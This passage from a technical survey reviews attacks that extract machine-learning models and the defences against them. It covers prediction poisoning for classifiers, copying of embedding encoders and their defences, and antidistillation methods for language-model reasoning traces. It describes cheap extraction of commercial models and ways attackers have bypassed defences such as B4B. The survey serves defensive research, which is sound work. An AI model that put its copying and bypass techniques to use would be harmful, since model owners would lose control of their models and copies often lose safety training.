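| CIFAR-10 | Distribution-aware | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knowledge-limited | 0.9 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | Distribution-aware | 3.0 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | Knowledge-limited | 6.1 | 7.5 | 12.3 | 50% |
| CUB200 | Distribution-aware | 10.4 | 11.4 | 15.3 | 68% |
| CUB200 | Knowledge-limited | 15.8 | 15.8 | 17.0 | 93% |

Random corruption achieves most of what GRAD² does on CUB200 but almost nothing on CIFAR-10, where the defence depends on which class is chosen. A good choice could deflect the attacker's updates, or it could produce a set of answers that is more harmful to learn, as the consistent errors from EMMA's fixed matrix seem to be.

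Changed labels account for part of the damage to the attacker's copy. Orekondy and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 copies on only the top-1 labels of MAD's answers, leaving out the altered probabilities, and the copies were still about 9 points less accurate than without a defence.

However, changed labels may not fully explain the copies' loss of accuracy. In the distribution-aware attack on CIFAR-10, GRAD² lowered the copy's accuracy by 7.4 points and the owner's by only one. Wrong labels alone would hardly cause such a loss if the defence changed labels about as rarely on the attacker's queries as on the owner's test images, but the number of changed query labels is unknown, as it is for MAD. The effect was more extreme with QUEEN. Copies trained on its full answers did no better than guessing, even though the labels in those answers were good enough to train a useful copy.

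Some evidence also counts against deflection as the main cause. Orekondy and colleagues trained copies with Adam and Adagrad, two optimisers that rescale each parameter's update separately and so change the direction of every step. MAD remained effective on CIFAR-10. If most of the damage came from the exact direction of the updates, changing the optimiser should have noticeably weakened the defence. Corrupted answers would still harm the copy, because they are the same whichever optimiser the attacker uses.

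For MAD, corrupted answers therefore seem the better explanation. For GRAD² on CIFAR-10 the question is open, and training the copy for longer could help settle it. If the copy's test accuracy recovers as it fits the stored answers more closely, deflection caused the drop. If accuracy stays low once the fit is nearly perfect, the damage comes from the answers or from what the copy learned from them about other images.

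## Encoders that return representations instead of class probabilities

The defences described so far all alter class probabilities. An encoder instead returns a long vector of numbers, called a representation or embedding, that describes the input without assigning it to a class. Developers usually train encoders by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. In a common method, the encoder learns to give similar representations to two distorted versions of the same image and dissimilar ones to different images. Customers send in their own images and train a small "downstream" classifier on the vectors they get back.

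### What a representation gives away

A standard image encoder, a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, returns 2,048 numbers for each image. An attacker can train a copy to match all of them, whereas probabilities for ten classes provide only nine independent numbers. The 2,048 numbers also describe features that matter for many tasks.

In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 encoder by training one copy on its representations and another on the labels from a classifier built on top of it. They scored each copy by freezing it, training one linear layer on top with labelled images from a task, and measuring accuracy on that task. On CIFAR-10, the copy trained on representations reached 75.5% and the copy trained on labels reached 66.9%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figures were 69.6% and 38.1%, because the second copy had learned little about digits from labels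 for animals and vehicles.

Their best attack on this encoder used a soft nearest neighbours loss, which is lower when the copy's output is closer to the owner's representation of the same image than to those of other images. With 9,000 queries, the copy reached 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.0% for the original, which was trained on 50,000 images. The queries came from the CIFAR-10 test set, which may have slightly inflated the result. When the attacker sent 50,000 images of house numbers instead, the best copy still reached 71.8%.

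Larger encoders were harder to copy well. An attacker used 250,000 queries to copy one trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images, and the copy scored 80.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.3% for the original. The copy was less than two points behind on FashionMNIST, an easier task.

Commercial encoders have proved cheap to copy. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) copied a paid encoder from Clarifai with 5,000 queries costing $16. On four tasks, classifiers built on the copy were 95% to 102% as accurate as those built on the original. The encoder was trained to give similar representations to distorted versions of an image, so the attacker can save queries by reusing one answer for all of them. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports similar success with text. Models trained on answers from OpenAI and Cohere closely imitated the companies' embeddings.

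### The gradient-similarity objective for representations

Dziedzic and colleagues worked out what prediction poisoning would require for an encoder. Let y be the owner's representation of an input x, ỹ the altered one, and F(x) the copy's output, each with n entries. Suppose that the attacker minimises the mean squared error:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ (F(x)ᵢ − yᵢ)²

The owner's answer doesn't depend on the copy's parameters, so only F(x) contributes to the derivative:

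∇L = (2/n) Σᵢ (F(x)ᵢ − yᵢ) ∇F(x)ᵢ

Stacking the n gradients ∇F(x)ᵢ as rows gives the copy's Jacobian J. The clean and poisoned updates are then

a = (2/n) Jᵀ(y − F(x))

b = (2/n) Jᵀ(ỹ − F(x))

These have the same form as a classifier's update, Jᵀ(y − p), with F(x) in place of p. As before, the owner has to take both J and the copy's output from a surrogate, here an encoder marked with the subscript s. If cosine is the measure of similarity, the factor 2/n drops out and the owner solves

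min over ỹ of cos( Jₛᵀ(y − Fₛ(x)), Jₛᵀ(ỹ − Fₛ(x)) )

This objective takes no account of honest customers, so Dziedzic and colleagues add a second one. A customer trains a downstream classifier C, with parameters φ, to predict a label t from the representation. Under cross-entropy, the customer's updates on the true and the altered representation are

c = Σₖ tₖ ∇log C(y)ₖ

d = Σₖ tₖ ∇log C(ỹ)ₖ

where the gradients are with respect to φ. The owner wants c and d to be as similar as possible while a and b are as different as possible. This takes a second surrogate, for the customer's classifier. The owner's answer also plays a different part in the two calculations. For the attacker it is the target of training, but for the customer it is the input, and the target is a label that the owner never sees.

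### What was tested and what was only argued

Dziedzic and colleagues conclude, without having tested this defence, that prediction poisoning does not suit encoders. They argue that the defence would be complicated and expensive, and that it depends on guesses about the attacker's loss and the customers' tasks.

What they did test was random noise, added to every entry of the representation. The attacker trained with squared error on 9,000 queries, and the table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10:

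| Standard deviation of the noise | Customer, mean 0 | Copy, mean 0 | Customer, mean 10 | Copy, mean 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 66.7% | 66.3% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 63.9% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 56.9% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 66.5% | 67.9% | 56.8% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 63.1% | 63.4% | 62.2% | 55.8% |

Noise with a mean of zero affected the customer and the copy about equally. Noise with a mean of 10 lowered the copy's accuracy by about ten points, but the loss hardly grew as the noise became more random. The harm must therefore come mostly from the constant 10 added to every entry, which an attacker could remove by subtracting the average answer. Dziedzic and colleagues describe the attacker in this test as non-adaptive, and say that a useful defence would need a wider gap between the customer's accuracy and the copy's.

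In a more selective version, the owner replaces an answer with heavy noise only if it closely resembles an earlier answer, which suggests that the attacker is sending distorted versions of the same image. This lowered a copy's accuracy from about 53% to between 41% and 46%, and lowered accuracy for honest customers by one or two points. The StolenEncoder attack would avoid this defense because it sends each image only once.

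### No corners to search

The solver in MAD checks the corners of the probability simplex, but a representation can be any vector of n numbers, so there is no simplex. If the owner limits the change to each entry separately, the allowed answers form a box, which in 2,048 dimensions has about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ corners, too many to check. If the owner limits the Euclidean length of the change, the allowed answers form a ball, which has no corners.

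An encoder's outputs don't have to lie on the probability simplex, which also means that QUEEN's reflected answer, ỹ = 2Fₛ(x) − y, is always valid without correction and reverses the surrogate's update exactly.

But this perfect reversal may do no harm. Suppose the surrogate is untrained and its outputs are close to zero. The owner then returns roughly −y for every image. The attacker can train a copy that outputs −y, as long as its last layer allows negative outputs. A linear classifier works just as well on −y as on y, with the signs of its weights flipped. The same holds for any invertible linear change to all the representations. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) applied random affine transformations, which combine a linear change with a shift, to an encoder's answers. A classifier trained on the results scored 90.24% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.41% on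 the original representations. So the angle between the updates is an even less reliable measure of harm for encoders than for classifiers, where swapping two classes at least produces wrong predictions.

Gradient redirection would avoid the search, because its objective is linear in ỹ. For a chosen direction z and a ball of radius ε, the best answer is

ỹ = y + ε Jₛz / ‖Jₛz‖

This doesn't require the copy's output or the whole Jacobian, which would have more than 40 billion entries per image for a ResNet-50 copy. No published work seems to have tested it.

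The all-ones direction would probably be a poor choice for z. It raises every output equally, and a copy that ends in an ordinary linear layer has no softmax to cancel that rise. The rise would use up part of the budget, and the attacker could remove it by subtracting each representation's mean from its entries.

### No label to preserve

A classifier's owner can at least guarantee honest customers the right top-1 label, but a representation has no top class, and customers may use it for tasks the owner doesn't know about. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that the owner could optimise for several likely tasks at once or require each customer to declare one. Each extra task adds constraints on ỹ.

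For the simplest downstream classifier, this obstacle is smaller than it looks. If C is a linear layer without biases and q is its output on y, the customer's update is the matrix (t − q)yᵀ. Writing q̃ for its output on ỹ, the similarity between c and d splits into two factors:

cos(c, d) = cos(t − q, t − q̃) × cos(y, ỹ)

If the weights start at zero, the classifier initially gives all classes the same probability for every input. The first factor is then 1 and the label has no effect, so the second objective only requires ỹ to point in nearly the same direction as y. The label matters later in training, once the classifier's outputs depend on the representation.

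The owner also has to set a perturbation budget without a natural scale. An L1 budget of 0.5 means the same thing for every classifier, but the entries of a representation can be any size, so a change that is negligible for one encoder could ruin the outputs of another.

### An unknown loss function

Attackers almost always train classifier copies with cross-entropy or an equivalent loss, but they have several good losses to choose from when copying an encoder. On the CIFAR-10 encoder, Dziedzic and colleagues got copies with 75.5% accuracy using squared error, 75.5% using InfoNCE and 76.9% using soft nearest neighbours. On the ImageNet encoder with 200,000 queries, InfoNCE reached 79.0% and squared error only 56.1%. The derivation above uses squared error, so it covers the weaker attack on the ImageNet encoder, which is the more commercially important case.

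InfoNCE is a contrastive loss, meaning that it compares each output with the answers for other images as well as with its own. In a simple form that uses inner products, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(F(xᵢ)·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(F(xᵢ)·yⱼ/τ) ]

where j runs over all the images in the training batch and τ is a constant. Differentiating gives the update

(1/τ) Jᵢᵀ( yᵢ − Σⱼ qᵢⱼ yⱼ )

Here qᵢⱼ is image j's share of the denominator. A weighted average of the owner's answers replaces F(x), and the copy's output affects only the weights. To predict this update, the owner would have to know which images share a batch, but attackers normally reshuffle the batches on every pass through the data. Each altered answer also affects the updates for all the other images in its batch.

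Adding the same vector to every answer leaves this update unchanged, because the vector cancels in the brackets and does not affect the weights. The constant offset that lowered the squared-error attacker's score by ten points would therefore have no effect here. Common versions of InfoNCE use cosine similarity, which makes the cancellation inexact.

In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) built their whole attack on a contrastive loss and found that it copied encoders better than conventional attacks did. An owner who assumes the attacker will train with squared error would be preparing for a method that a well-informed attacker has reason to avoid.

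### Customers and attackers learn from the same vectors

The most serious obstacle is that the two objectives can directly conflict. When a copy's outputs are still close to zero, its clean update is about (2/n)Jᵀy and its poisoned update is about (2/n)Jᵀỹ. In a linear last layer, the angle between these updates equals the angle between y and ỹ, which the customer's objective is meant to keep small.

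In two dimensions, suppose the owner's representation is (3, 4) and the altered one is (4, 3), about 16° away. If the attacker's copy outputs (0, 0), its last-layer update also turns by 16°. If the copy is nearly trained and outputs (2.7, 3.6), the clean error is (0.3, 0.4) and the poisoned one is (1.3, −0.6), so the update turns by 78°. The owner can therefore turn the attacker's update a lot while turning customers' vectors only a little, but only when the copy is already good.

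Cruder alterations can hurt honest customers more than attackers. Liu and colleagues tested rounding and truncation on an encoder trained on STL10, a set of everyday photographs, with traffic sign recognition as the downstream task. When the owner rounded each entry to one decimal place, the honest customer's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 66.3%, while the stolen copy still reached 75.1%. When the owner kept only the 50 largest of 512 entries, the customer's accuracy was 67.9% and the copy's was 72.7%. The copy probably did better because it averages out the errors over many images, whereas the customer has to feed each damaged vector into a classifier.

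Liu and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a surrogate-based defence for encoders, which they call feature poisoning. The owner trains a surrogate encoder fₛ and looks for the change δ that maximises its loss:

max over δ of d(y + δ, fₛ(x)) + λ d(y + δ, fₛ(A(x))), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here d is a distance, A(x) is a distorted version of the image, and λ weights the second term. To favour the owner, the researchers gave the surrogate the attacker's exact training settings but trained it on the owner's data.

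This differs from reducing gradient similarity. If d is Euclidean distance and the second term is left out, the best δ points in the direction from the surrogate's output to y, so the altered answer lies beyond y on the same line. It therefore makes the surrogate's update larger without changing its direction. Any damage has to come from what the copy learns by fitting the altered answers.

The table gives accuracy on traffic signs for encoders trained on three datasets (Food101 contains pictures of dishes), with ε as the Euclidean length of the change:

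| Owner's training data | Customer, no defence | Copy, no defence | Customer, ε = 3 | Copy, ε = 3 | Customer, ε = 7 | Copy, ε = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 75.0% | 74.6% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Food101 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 74.1% | 72.8% | 63.3% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 71.1% | 75.8% | 68.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the defence weakens the copy only by weakening the service, which is fair for the first two encoders. On the third, a change of length 3 lowered the copy's score by eight points without lowering the customer's, so a surrogate can sometimes find a change that harms only the copy. This is one favourable case, in which the surrogate knew the attacker's settings.

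Later work can make such defences look stronger than they were. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a drop in a copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07% as evidence that perturbation works. But in that test, which used the Food101 encoder and a limit on each entry, the honest customer's accuracy also fell, from 79.7% to 49.5%. The attack in *BESA* repairs altered representations before training a copy on them. It raised copies' accuracy by up to 24.6 points when the defence was truncation, rounding, Gaussian noise or a combination of these, but it was not tested against feature poisoning with a surrogate.

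### Encoder defences since 2022

B4B, the 2023 defence of Dubiński and colleagues, drops the search for an alteration that harms only the attacker. It tries to tell attackers from customers by their query history instead. A customer with one task sends similar images, whose representations fill a small part of the space of possible outputs, while an attacker who wants the whole encoder has to cover much more of it. The owner divides the space into 4,096 buckets, tracks the fraction E that each account has filled, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

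σ = λ(exp(ln(α/λ) × E/β) − 1)

with λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8. At E = 0.3, more than the ordinary tasks in their tests filled with 50,000 queries, σ is about 0.0002. At E = 0.8, which took about 100,000 ImageNet queries, it is 1.

The defense reduced honest customers' accuracy by less than one point. It reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a copy made with 50,000 ImageNet queries from 65.2% to 35.7%, and that of a copy made with 100,000 from 68.1% to 12.0%, so more queries made the copy worse under the defense. To stop attackers from spreading their queries over several accounts, the owner also applies a different random transformation to each account's representations. An attacker with two accounts of 50,000 queries each had to map one set of representations onto the other, and the resulting copy reached 39.6% accuracy.

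B4B does not use a surrogate or estimate the attacker's gradients. It also assumes nothing about the attacker's loss, which is a clear advantage over the objective of Dziedzic and colleagues. But it cannot protect an answer without knowing who asked for it. In *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder*, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) have since bypassed all three of its parts and produced copies that perform almost as well as the original.

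Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *ADAGE*, applied the same idea to graph neural networks, some of which return an embedding for each node in a graph. The model's owner identifies communities, which are groups of densely linked nodes, and alters answers more strongly as an account's queries reach more of them. This defence again depends on query history, not gradients. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) objects that an attacker can exploit the period before enough history accumulates. A method that estimates gradients for each query would avoid this delay, but researchers have mostly applied such methods to classifiers. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) surveys defences and gives random Gaussian noise as the example for embeddings and prediction poisoning as an example for class probabilities.

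None of these encoder defences estimates the attacker's gradients, and the two-surrogate objective from 2022 seems never to have been tested experimentally. Dziedzic and colleagues themselves considered watermarks more promising, and some recent work uses them. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) adds a signal to each embedding that should survive in a copied model, so that the owner can prove the theft afterwards. The signal must be small enough to leave the embedding useful, but it doesn't need to stop the copy from learning well.

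## Language models: using a proxy student to make generated text hard to learn from

A language model returns text instead of a vector. It computes a posterior over its vocabulary, draws one token (a word or part of a word), appends it to the text and repeats. The attacker sees the tokens but not their probabilities, so the owner can't defend the model by moving probability from one class to another within an answer. Defences for language models instead change which tokens the model tends to generate, and most use a small language model, the proxy student, as the surrogate.

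### Sampled tokens and the size of the vocabulary

Let x be the text so far, q(v) the probability that the owner's model gives to token v as the next one, and p(v | x) the probability that the copy gives it. The attacker trains the copy to predict the token that arrived, so the update is ∇log p(v | x), a single row of G. Which row it is depends on the draw. Averaged over many draws, the update is

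Σᵥ q(v) ∇log p(v | x) = Gᵀq

This is the same expression as for a classifier, so an owner who samples from altered probabilities q̃ changes the average update just as if the attacker had seen an altered posterior. But each token depends on the ones before it, so one odd choice can affect the rest of the answer.

The owner also has more freedom with a language model than with a classifier, because there are many good ways to explain a calculation but only one right label for a picture of a cat. The owner has to preserve the final answer and keep the text readable, instead of preserving a top-1 label.

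The main technical obstacle is the size of G. For a copy with 3 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, G would have 1.5 × 10¹⁴ entries for each token of an answer.

### Choosing among whole translations

The first attempt to get around this came from machine translation. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the Google, Bing and Systran translation services by training models on the services' output. The English-to-German copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. The researchers estimated that the data cost as little as $10.

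Their defence keeps MAD's objective but searches over complete sentences:

1. Generate the usual translation and 100 alternatives.
2. Discard any alternative whose overlap with the usual translation is below a BLEU threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
3. Compute the gradient for each remaining alternative on ten surrogates, saved at ten different epochs of training.
4. Return the alternative whose gradient makes the largest angle with that of the usual translation.

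If no alternative passes the threshold, or if the largest angle is below average, the owner returns the usual translation. The alternatives are often almost the same as the usual translation. For a German sentence about rooms, one alternative replaced "other places in the country" with "other sites in the country".

This needs one gradient per sentence and surrogate instead of one per class, and can take up to a thousand backward passes per sentence. The ten surrogates cover different stages of the copy's training. In one setting, the copy's score fell from 34.5 to 32.7 and the original's from 34.6 to 33.8, giving the owner an advantage of about one point, which Wallace and colleagues call small. The test also favoured the owner, because the copy had the same architecture and training sentences as the original. The test compared the defence with one that lowers both scores equally, rather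 than with a random choice among the same alternatives, so the result doesn't show how much the gradients contributed.

### Copying of commercial language models

Reasoning traces, which show a model's working as well as its answer, have given attackers a more valuable target. The campaign against Claude, which involved 16 million exchanges, is one example. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) cites a January 2025 *New York Times* report that OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had used OpenAI's model to train a competitor. In February 2026, Anthropic published a statement on detecting and preventing what it calls distillation attacks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) cites that statement and two responses from Washington in April 2026, a White House memorandum on "adversarial distillation" and a House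 bill to deter the theft of American AI models.

Savani and colleagues write that the threat of extraction gives companies a reason to hide token probabilities, summarise reasoning traces or restrict access in other ways. Hartman and colleagues write that summarising is already common but can introduce errors and leave out key steps. Both groups warn that copies often lose the original model's safety training. The defences below are meant to let the owner show a full trace that is of little use for training a copy.

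### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues make the choice token by token. The owner picks a proxy student with parameters w and a task loss ℓ(w), which measures how badly the proxy predicts good solutions to a fixed set of problems. If the proxy trained on token v for one step of size η, its parameters would become

w⁺ = w + η ∇log p(v | x; w)

and its task loss would change by

Δ(v) = ℓ(w⁺) − ℓ(w)

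A positive Δ(v) means that learning this token makes the proxy worse at the task. The owner therefore makes such tokens more likely by sampling from

q̃(v) ∝ exp( log q(v)/τ + λΔ(v) )

where λ sets the strength of the defence. The temperature τ controls how random the sampling is, and a higher value spreads probability more evenly.

Calculating Δ(v) directly would take one gradient and one full evaluation of the task loss for every token in the vocabulary. For a small step, however, a first-order expansion gives

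Δ(v)/η → ⟨∇ℓ(w), ∇log p(v | x; w)⟩ as η → 0

The owner can absorb η into λ. The gradient of the task loss, g = ∇ℓ(w), depends on neither the token nor the text so far, so the owner computes it once and stores it. The inner product that remains is also the rate at which log p(v | x; w) changes as the proxy's parameters move along g. With a small number h, the owner can estimate this rate by a finite difference:

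Δ̂(v) = [ log p(v | x; w + hg) − log p(v | x; w) ] / h

A single forward pass through a language model gives the log-probabilities of all tokens. Two passes, one through the proxy and one through a copy with its weights shifted slightly along g, therefore give Δ̂ for the whole vocabulary. The shift makes the copy worse at the task, so the defence favours tokens that a slightly worse model would be more likely to generate.

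Gradient redirection uses the same calculation. The rows of G are the gradients ∇log p(v | x; w), so Δ̂ approximates Gz with z = ∇ℓ(w). Mazeika and colleagues computed Gz by double backpropagation and used the all-ones direction for z. Savani and colleagues instead use the direction that raises the proxy's task loss fastest at its current parameters.

The two methods limit the change to the answer differently. Gradient redirection moves a fixed amount of probability to the class with the highest value. The sampling rule above instead gives the distribution that maximises

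λ Σᵥ q̃(v)Δ̂(v) − KL(q̃ ‖ q_τ)

where q_τ is the owner's distribution at temperature τ and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term penalises moving away from what the owner's model would normally write. In the earlier redirection example, the posterior was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the class values were (−1, 0.5, 2). With λ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the new probabilities are (0.356, 0.377, 0.266), and the average value rises from −0.25 to 0.36.

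This penalty does not strictly exclude any token. If τ = 1, a token with probability 10⁻⁵ becomes more likely than one with probability 0.5 once its λΔ̂ is more than about 10.8 larger. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the highest values of λΔ̂ may well belong to tokens that make no sense in context. This would explain the nonsense that antidistillation sampling often produces.

The finite difference adds its own error. If h is too large, the log-probabilities no longer change in proportion to it. If h is too small, rounding error hides the difference, because these models store numbers to only two or three significant digits. Savani and colleagues compared the estimate with exact derivatives and found it accurate for values of h between these extremes, though memory limits meant they ran this check on GPT2-Large, an older and smaller model. They chose h = 10⁻⁴ for the main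 experiments by trial and error, and they recommend tuning it on the actual proxy.

### What the sampling did to the copies

The owner's model in these experiments was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the attacker trained Llama-3.2-3B, so the proxy and the copy came from different model families. The tests used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

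On both, copies trained on text from antidistillation sampling did worse than copies trained on text from ordinary sampling at a higher temperature, when the owner's model was equally accurate. In one comparison, antidistillation sampling left the owner's model about 70% accurate and made the copy less accurate than it was before training on the traces. Raising the temperature hurt the copy as much only when the owner's accuracy fell to about 20%.

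The 70% probably refers to GSM8K, because the sample traces for word problems include a setting at 70.8%. That would be a large loss of accuracy for the owner, since Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) measured 88.8% for the same model on GSM8K without a defence in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*.

Savani and colleagues also tested whether the gradient calculation helps. They shuffled the values of Δ̂ among the tokens and flipped signs at random, which keeps the size of the changes but removes the information about which tokens are harmful. They call this a strong baseline and report the comparison only as a plot.

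The defense also makes the traces harder to read, as the samples show. At an owner's accuracy of 82%, the trace reads normally apart from an odd phrase or two near the end. At 70.8%, a trace about a painter's sales opens with repetitions of "fiber" and a statement that the model is not designed to help with sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. At 28.4%, long stretches are gibberish in English and Chinese. Much of this damage doesn't show up in the accuracy figures because the testers end each trace with a fixed phrase that makes the model state a final answer.

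### Using the proxy only during training

Two later methods run the proxy while training the defence and then deploy without it. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain the last layer of the owner's model, the one that turns internal features into logits. With q as the owner's distribution and pᵢ as that of proxy i, the training minimises

L = L_task − λ × average over i of KL(q ‖ pᵢ)

The first term keeps the answers correct, and the second pushes the model's text away from what the proxies would predict. It applies only to the reasoning and not to the final answer. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but its text makes clear that the divergence should grow.)

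DOGe uses the proxies' outputs but not their Jacobians, so it does not estimate how an answer would change the copy's parameters. The paper includes a theorem that the method degrades copies, but the proof assumes that text far from the proxies' predictions is also hard for other models to learn, which is most of what needs to be proved.

Li and colleagues trained the defence on GSM8K for 100 steps. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose by 1.5 points on GSM8K and fell by 2.4 on a set of science questions. A Gemma copy lost 22.7 points on GSM8K and 39 on a test of common sense. It isn't clear what these losses are measured against, because the paper says in one place that the baseline copies were trained on undefended traces and in another that they weren't trained on any. The defence's strength, λ, also needs careful tuning. When it was about three times the default,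 the accuracy of both the owner's model and the copy fell to nearly zero.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, leave the owner's model unchanged and train an adapter, a small added module that corrects its logits. During training, the proxy takes one temporary step that makes it worse at predicting the owner's traces:

w⁺ = w + ρ ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

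Here L is the proxy's cross-entropy on those traces and ρ is the length of the step. The adapter then learns to move the owner's distribution towards that of the worsened proxy, using only the proxy's 50 most probable tokens, a restriction meant to keep out nonsense. Other loss terms keep the result close to what the owner's model would normally write.

The two aims can conflict, so the method adjusts their balance at every step. If a is the gradient of the loss that makes copying harder and u is the gradient of the loss that preserves quality, the adapter follows

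u + c·a, with c = max(0, κ − ⟨u, a⟩/‖a‖²)

The inner product of this combined gradient with a is κ‖a‖² whenever c is positive. Each step therefore makes a minimum amount of progress against copying, however strongly u points the other way. After training, the owner can weaken the defence by multiplying the adapter's correction by a number between 0 and 1.

The temporary step may contribute little. Its length is 0.001, spread over about 1.5 billion parameters, so a typical parameter moves by about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and the proxy's predictions should hardly change. The adapter would then mostly learn to write like a smaller model. When Dao and colleagues left out the step at their strongest setting, the copy's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 41.0%, but the difference could be chance, because three repeats of the full method at that setting averaged 39.2% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. At the three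 milder settings, leaving out the step changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +2.6 points.

DOGe moves the text away from the proxy's predictions and the adapter moves it towards them, but both make the text worse for training. This suggests that the precise direction matters less than the gradient argument implies.

### Editing a finished trace

In Ma and colleagues' method, the owner's model writes a normal trace and a second language model rewrites it. In the simplest version, the owner instructs the second model to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the answer. In a better version, another language model proposes instructions, and the owner scores each one by using it to rewrite 100 traces, training three proxy students on the result and measuring how much accuracy they lose. This takes a lot of computation, but it measures the effect of training directly, without estimating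 a gradient. The highest-scoring instruction was to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon".

The table gives accuracy before and after rewriting with that instruction:

| Copy | GSM8K, clean traces | GSM8K, rewritten | MATH, clean traces | MATH, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 15.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 44.2% | 13.7% |

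The owner's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, partly because the rewriter was larger than the owner's model (120 billion parameters compared with 7 billion) and corrected some of the original mistakes. The defence still works without a larger rewriter, though less well. When Ma and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite its own traces, the owner's accuracy was 88.1% and the Llama-3.2-3B copy reached 30.2%. When a 120-billion-parameter model served as both the owner's model and the rewriter, the copy reached 19.9%, compared with 54.5% when trained on clean traces.

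Ma and colleagues also tried versions that use the proxy's gradients. These shift the tokens' internal vectors in the direction that should raise the proxy's loss, then replace each shifted vector with the nearest real token. One version accounts for how a training step would change the proxy, much as antidistillation sampling does. All of them harmed copies less than the written instructions did. Ma and colleagues did not investigate why, but replacing the shifted vectors with real tokens may undo much of the calculated shift.

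TARS, a method from Hartman and colleagues, deletes sentences that strongly influence the rest of the trace, without using a proxy. It finds them by measuring how strongly the owner's model attends to each sentence from much later in the text, and it deletes plans, self-checks and statements of doubt first. It leaves the final answer unchanged, so the owner's accuracy can't fall. Deleting random sentences harmed copies much less than TARS did. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, TARS had no effect on the copies.

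### Accuracy compared with antidistillation sampling

The most careful comparison comes from Dao and colleagues, who used the same owner's model and copy as Savani and colleagues and ran every GSM8K setting three times. Before training on any traces, the copy scored 43.5%. Each cell gives the owner's accuracy first and the copy's second:

| Setting | Higher temperature | Antidistillation sampling | Logit adapter |
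|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 89.4% / 57.5% | 89.2% / 60.5% | 89.4% / 56.1% |
| Second | 88.5% / 56.8% | 84.5% / 56.3% | 83.0% / 52.2% |
| Third | 88.3% / 57.7% | 79.1% / 50.8% | 79.9% / 47.7% |
| Strongest | 59.8% / 56.1% | 66.3% / 40.4% | 68.2% / 39.2% |

These results support the original finding. Under antidistillation sampling, the copy fell below its starting level when the owner's model was between 79% and 66% accurate, which fits the figure of 70%. Raising the temperature ruined the owner's model but had little effect on the copy, so the effect of antidistillation sampling isn't just noise.

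The milder settings achieved little. At the second setting, antidistillation sampling lowered the owner's score by four points compared with a higher temperature, but lowered the copy's by only half a point. The adapter did better at the first three settings, by 3 to 4.5 points. But the attacker still gained from the traces at all three, because every copy finished above 43.5%.

In Dao and colleagues' tests on MATH, antidistillation sampling had almost no effect at any setting, and the copy's accuracy stayed between 13.1% and 14.0%. With the strongest adapter, the copy's accuracy fell to 10.9% and the owner's fell to 45.6%. When the team reran DOGe on GSM8K, it did no better than antidistillation sampling. Some training runs collapsed, and in the usable ones the owner's model scored 83% to 87% and the copy scored 55% to 57%.

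In Ma and colleagues' plots, rewriting gives the owner higher accuracy and the copy lower accuracy than either antidistillation sampling or DOGe. TARS reduces accuracy less than antidistillation sampling does, for both the copy and the owner. In one test on MATH, TARS traces gave the right answer 55.6% of the time, and a Gemma copy reached 11.9% accuracy. Under antidistillation sampling, the traces were right 36.6% of the time, and the copy reached 7.9%.

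Comparisons across these papers are unreliable because each team tuned antidistillation sampling differently. Savani and colleagues used h = 10⁻⁴, Ma and colleagues used 10⁻³, and Hartman and colleagues used 10⁻² in at least some tests. On GSM8K, even the mildest setting Hartman and colleagues tried reduced the accuracy of the owner's model from 88.9% to 38.6%, far below the method's intended operating range, so their results make the method look worse than it needs to.

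### Readability

All three papers from 2026 criticise antidistillation sampling for producing unreadable text. Hartman and colleagues measured this on 2,470 MATH problems, at a setting that lowered the traces' accuracy from 56.0% to 36.3%. About 41% of the tokens were consecutive repetitions, compared with almost none in the original traces, and 59.5% of the traces broke down into loops or heavy repetition.

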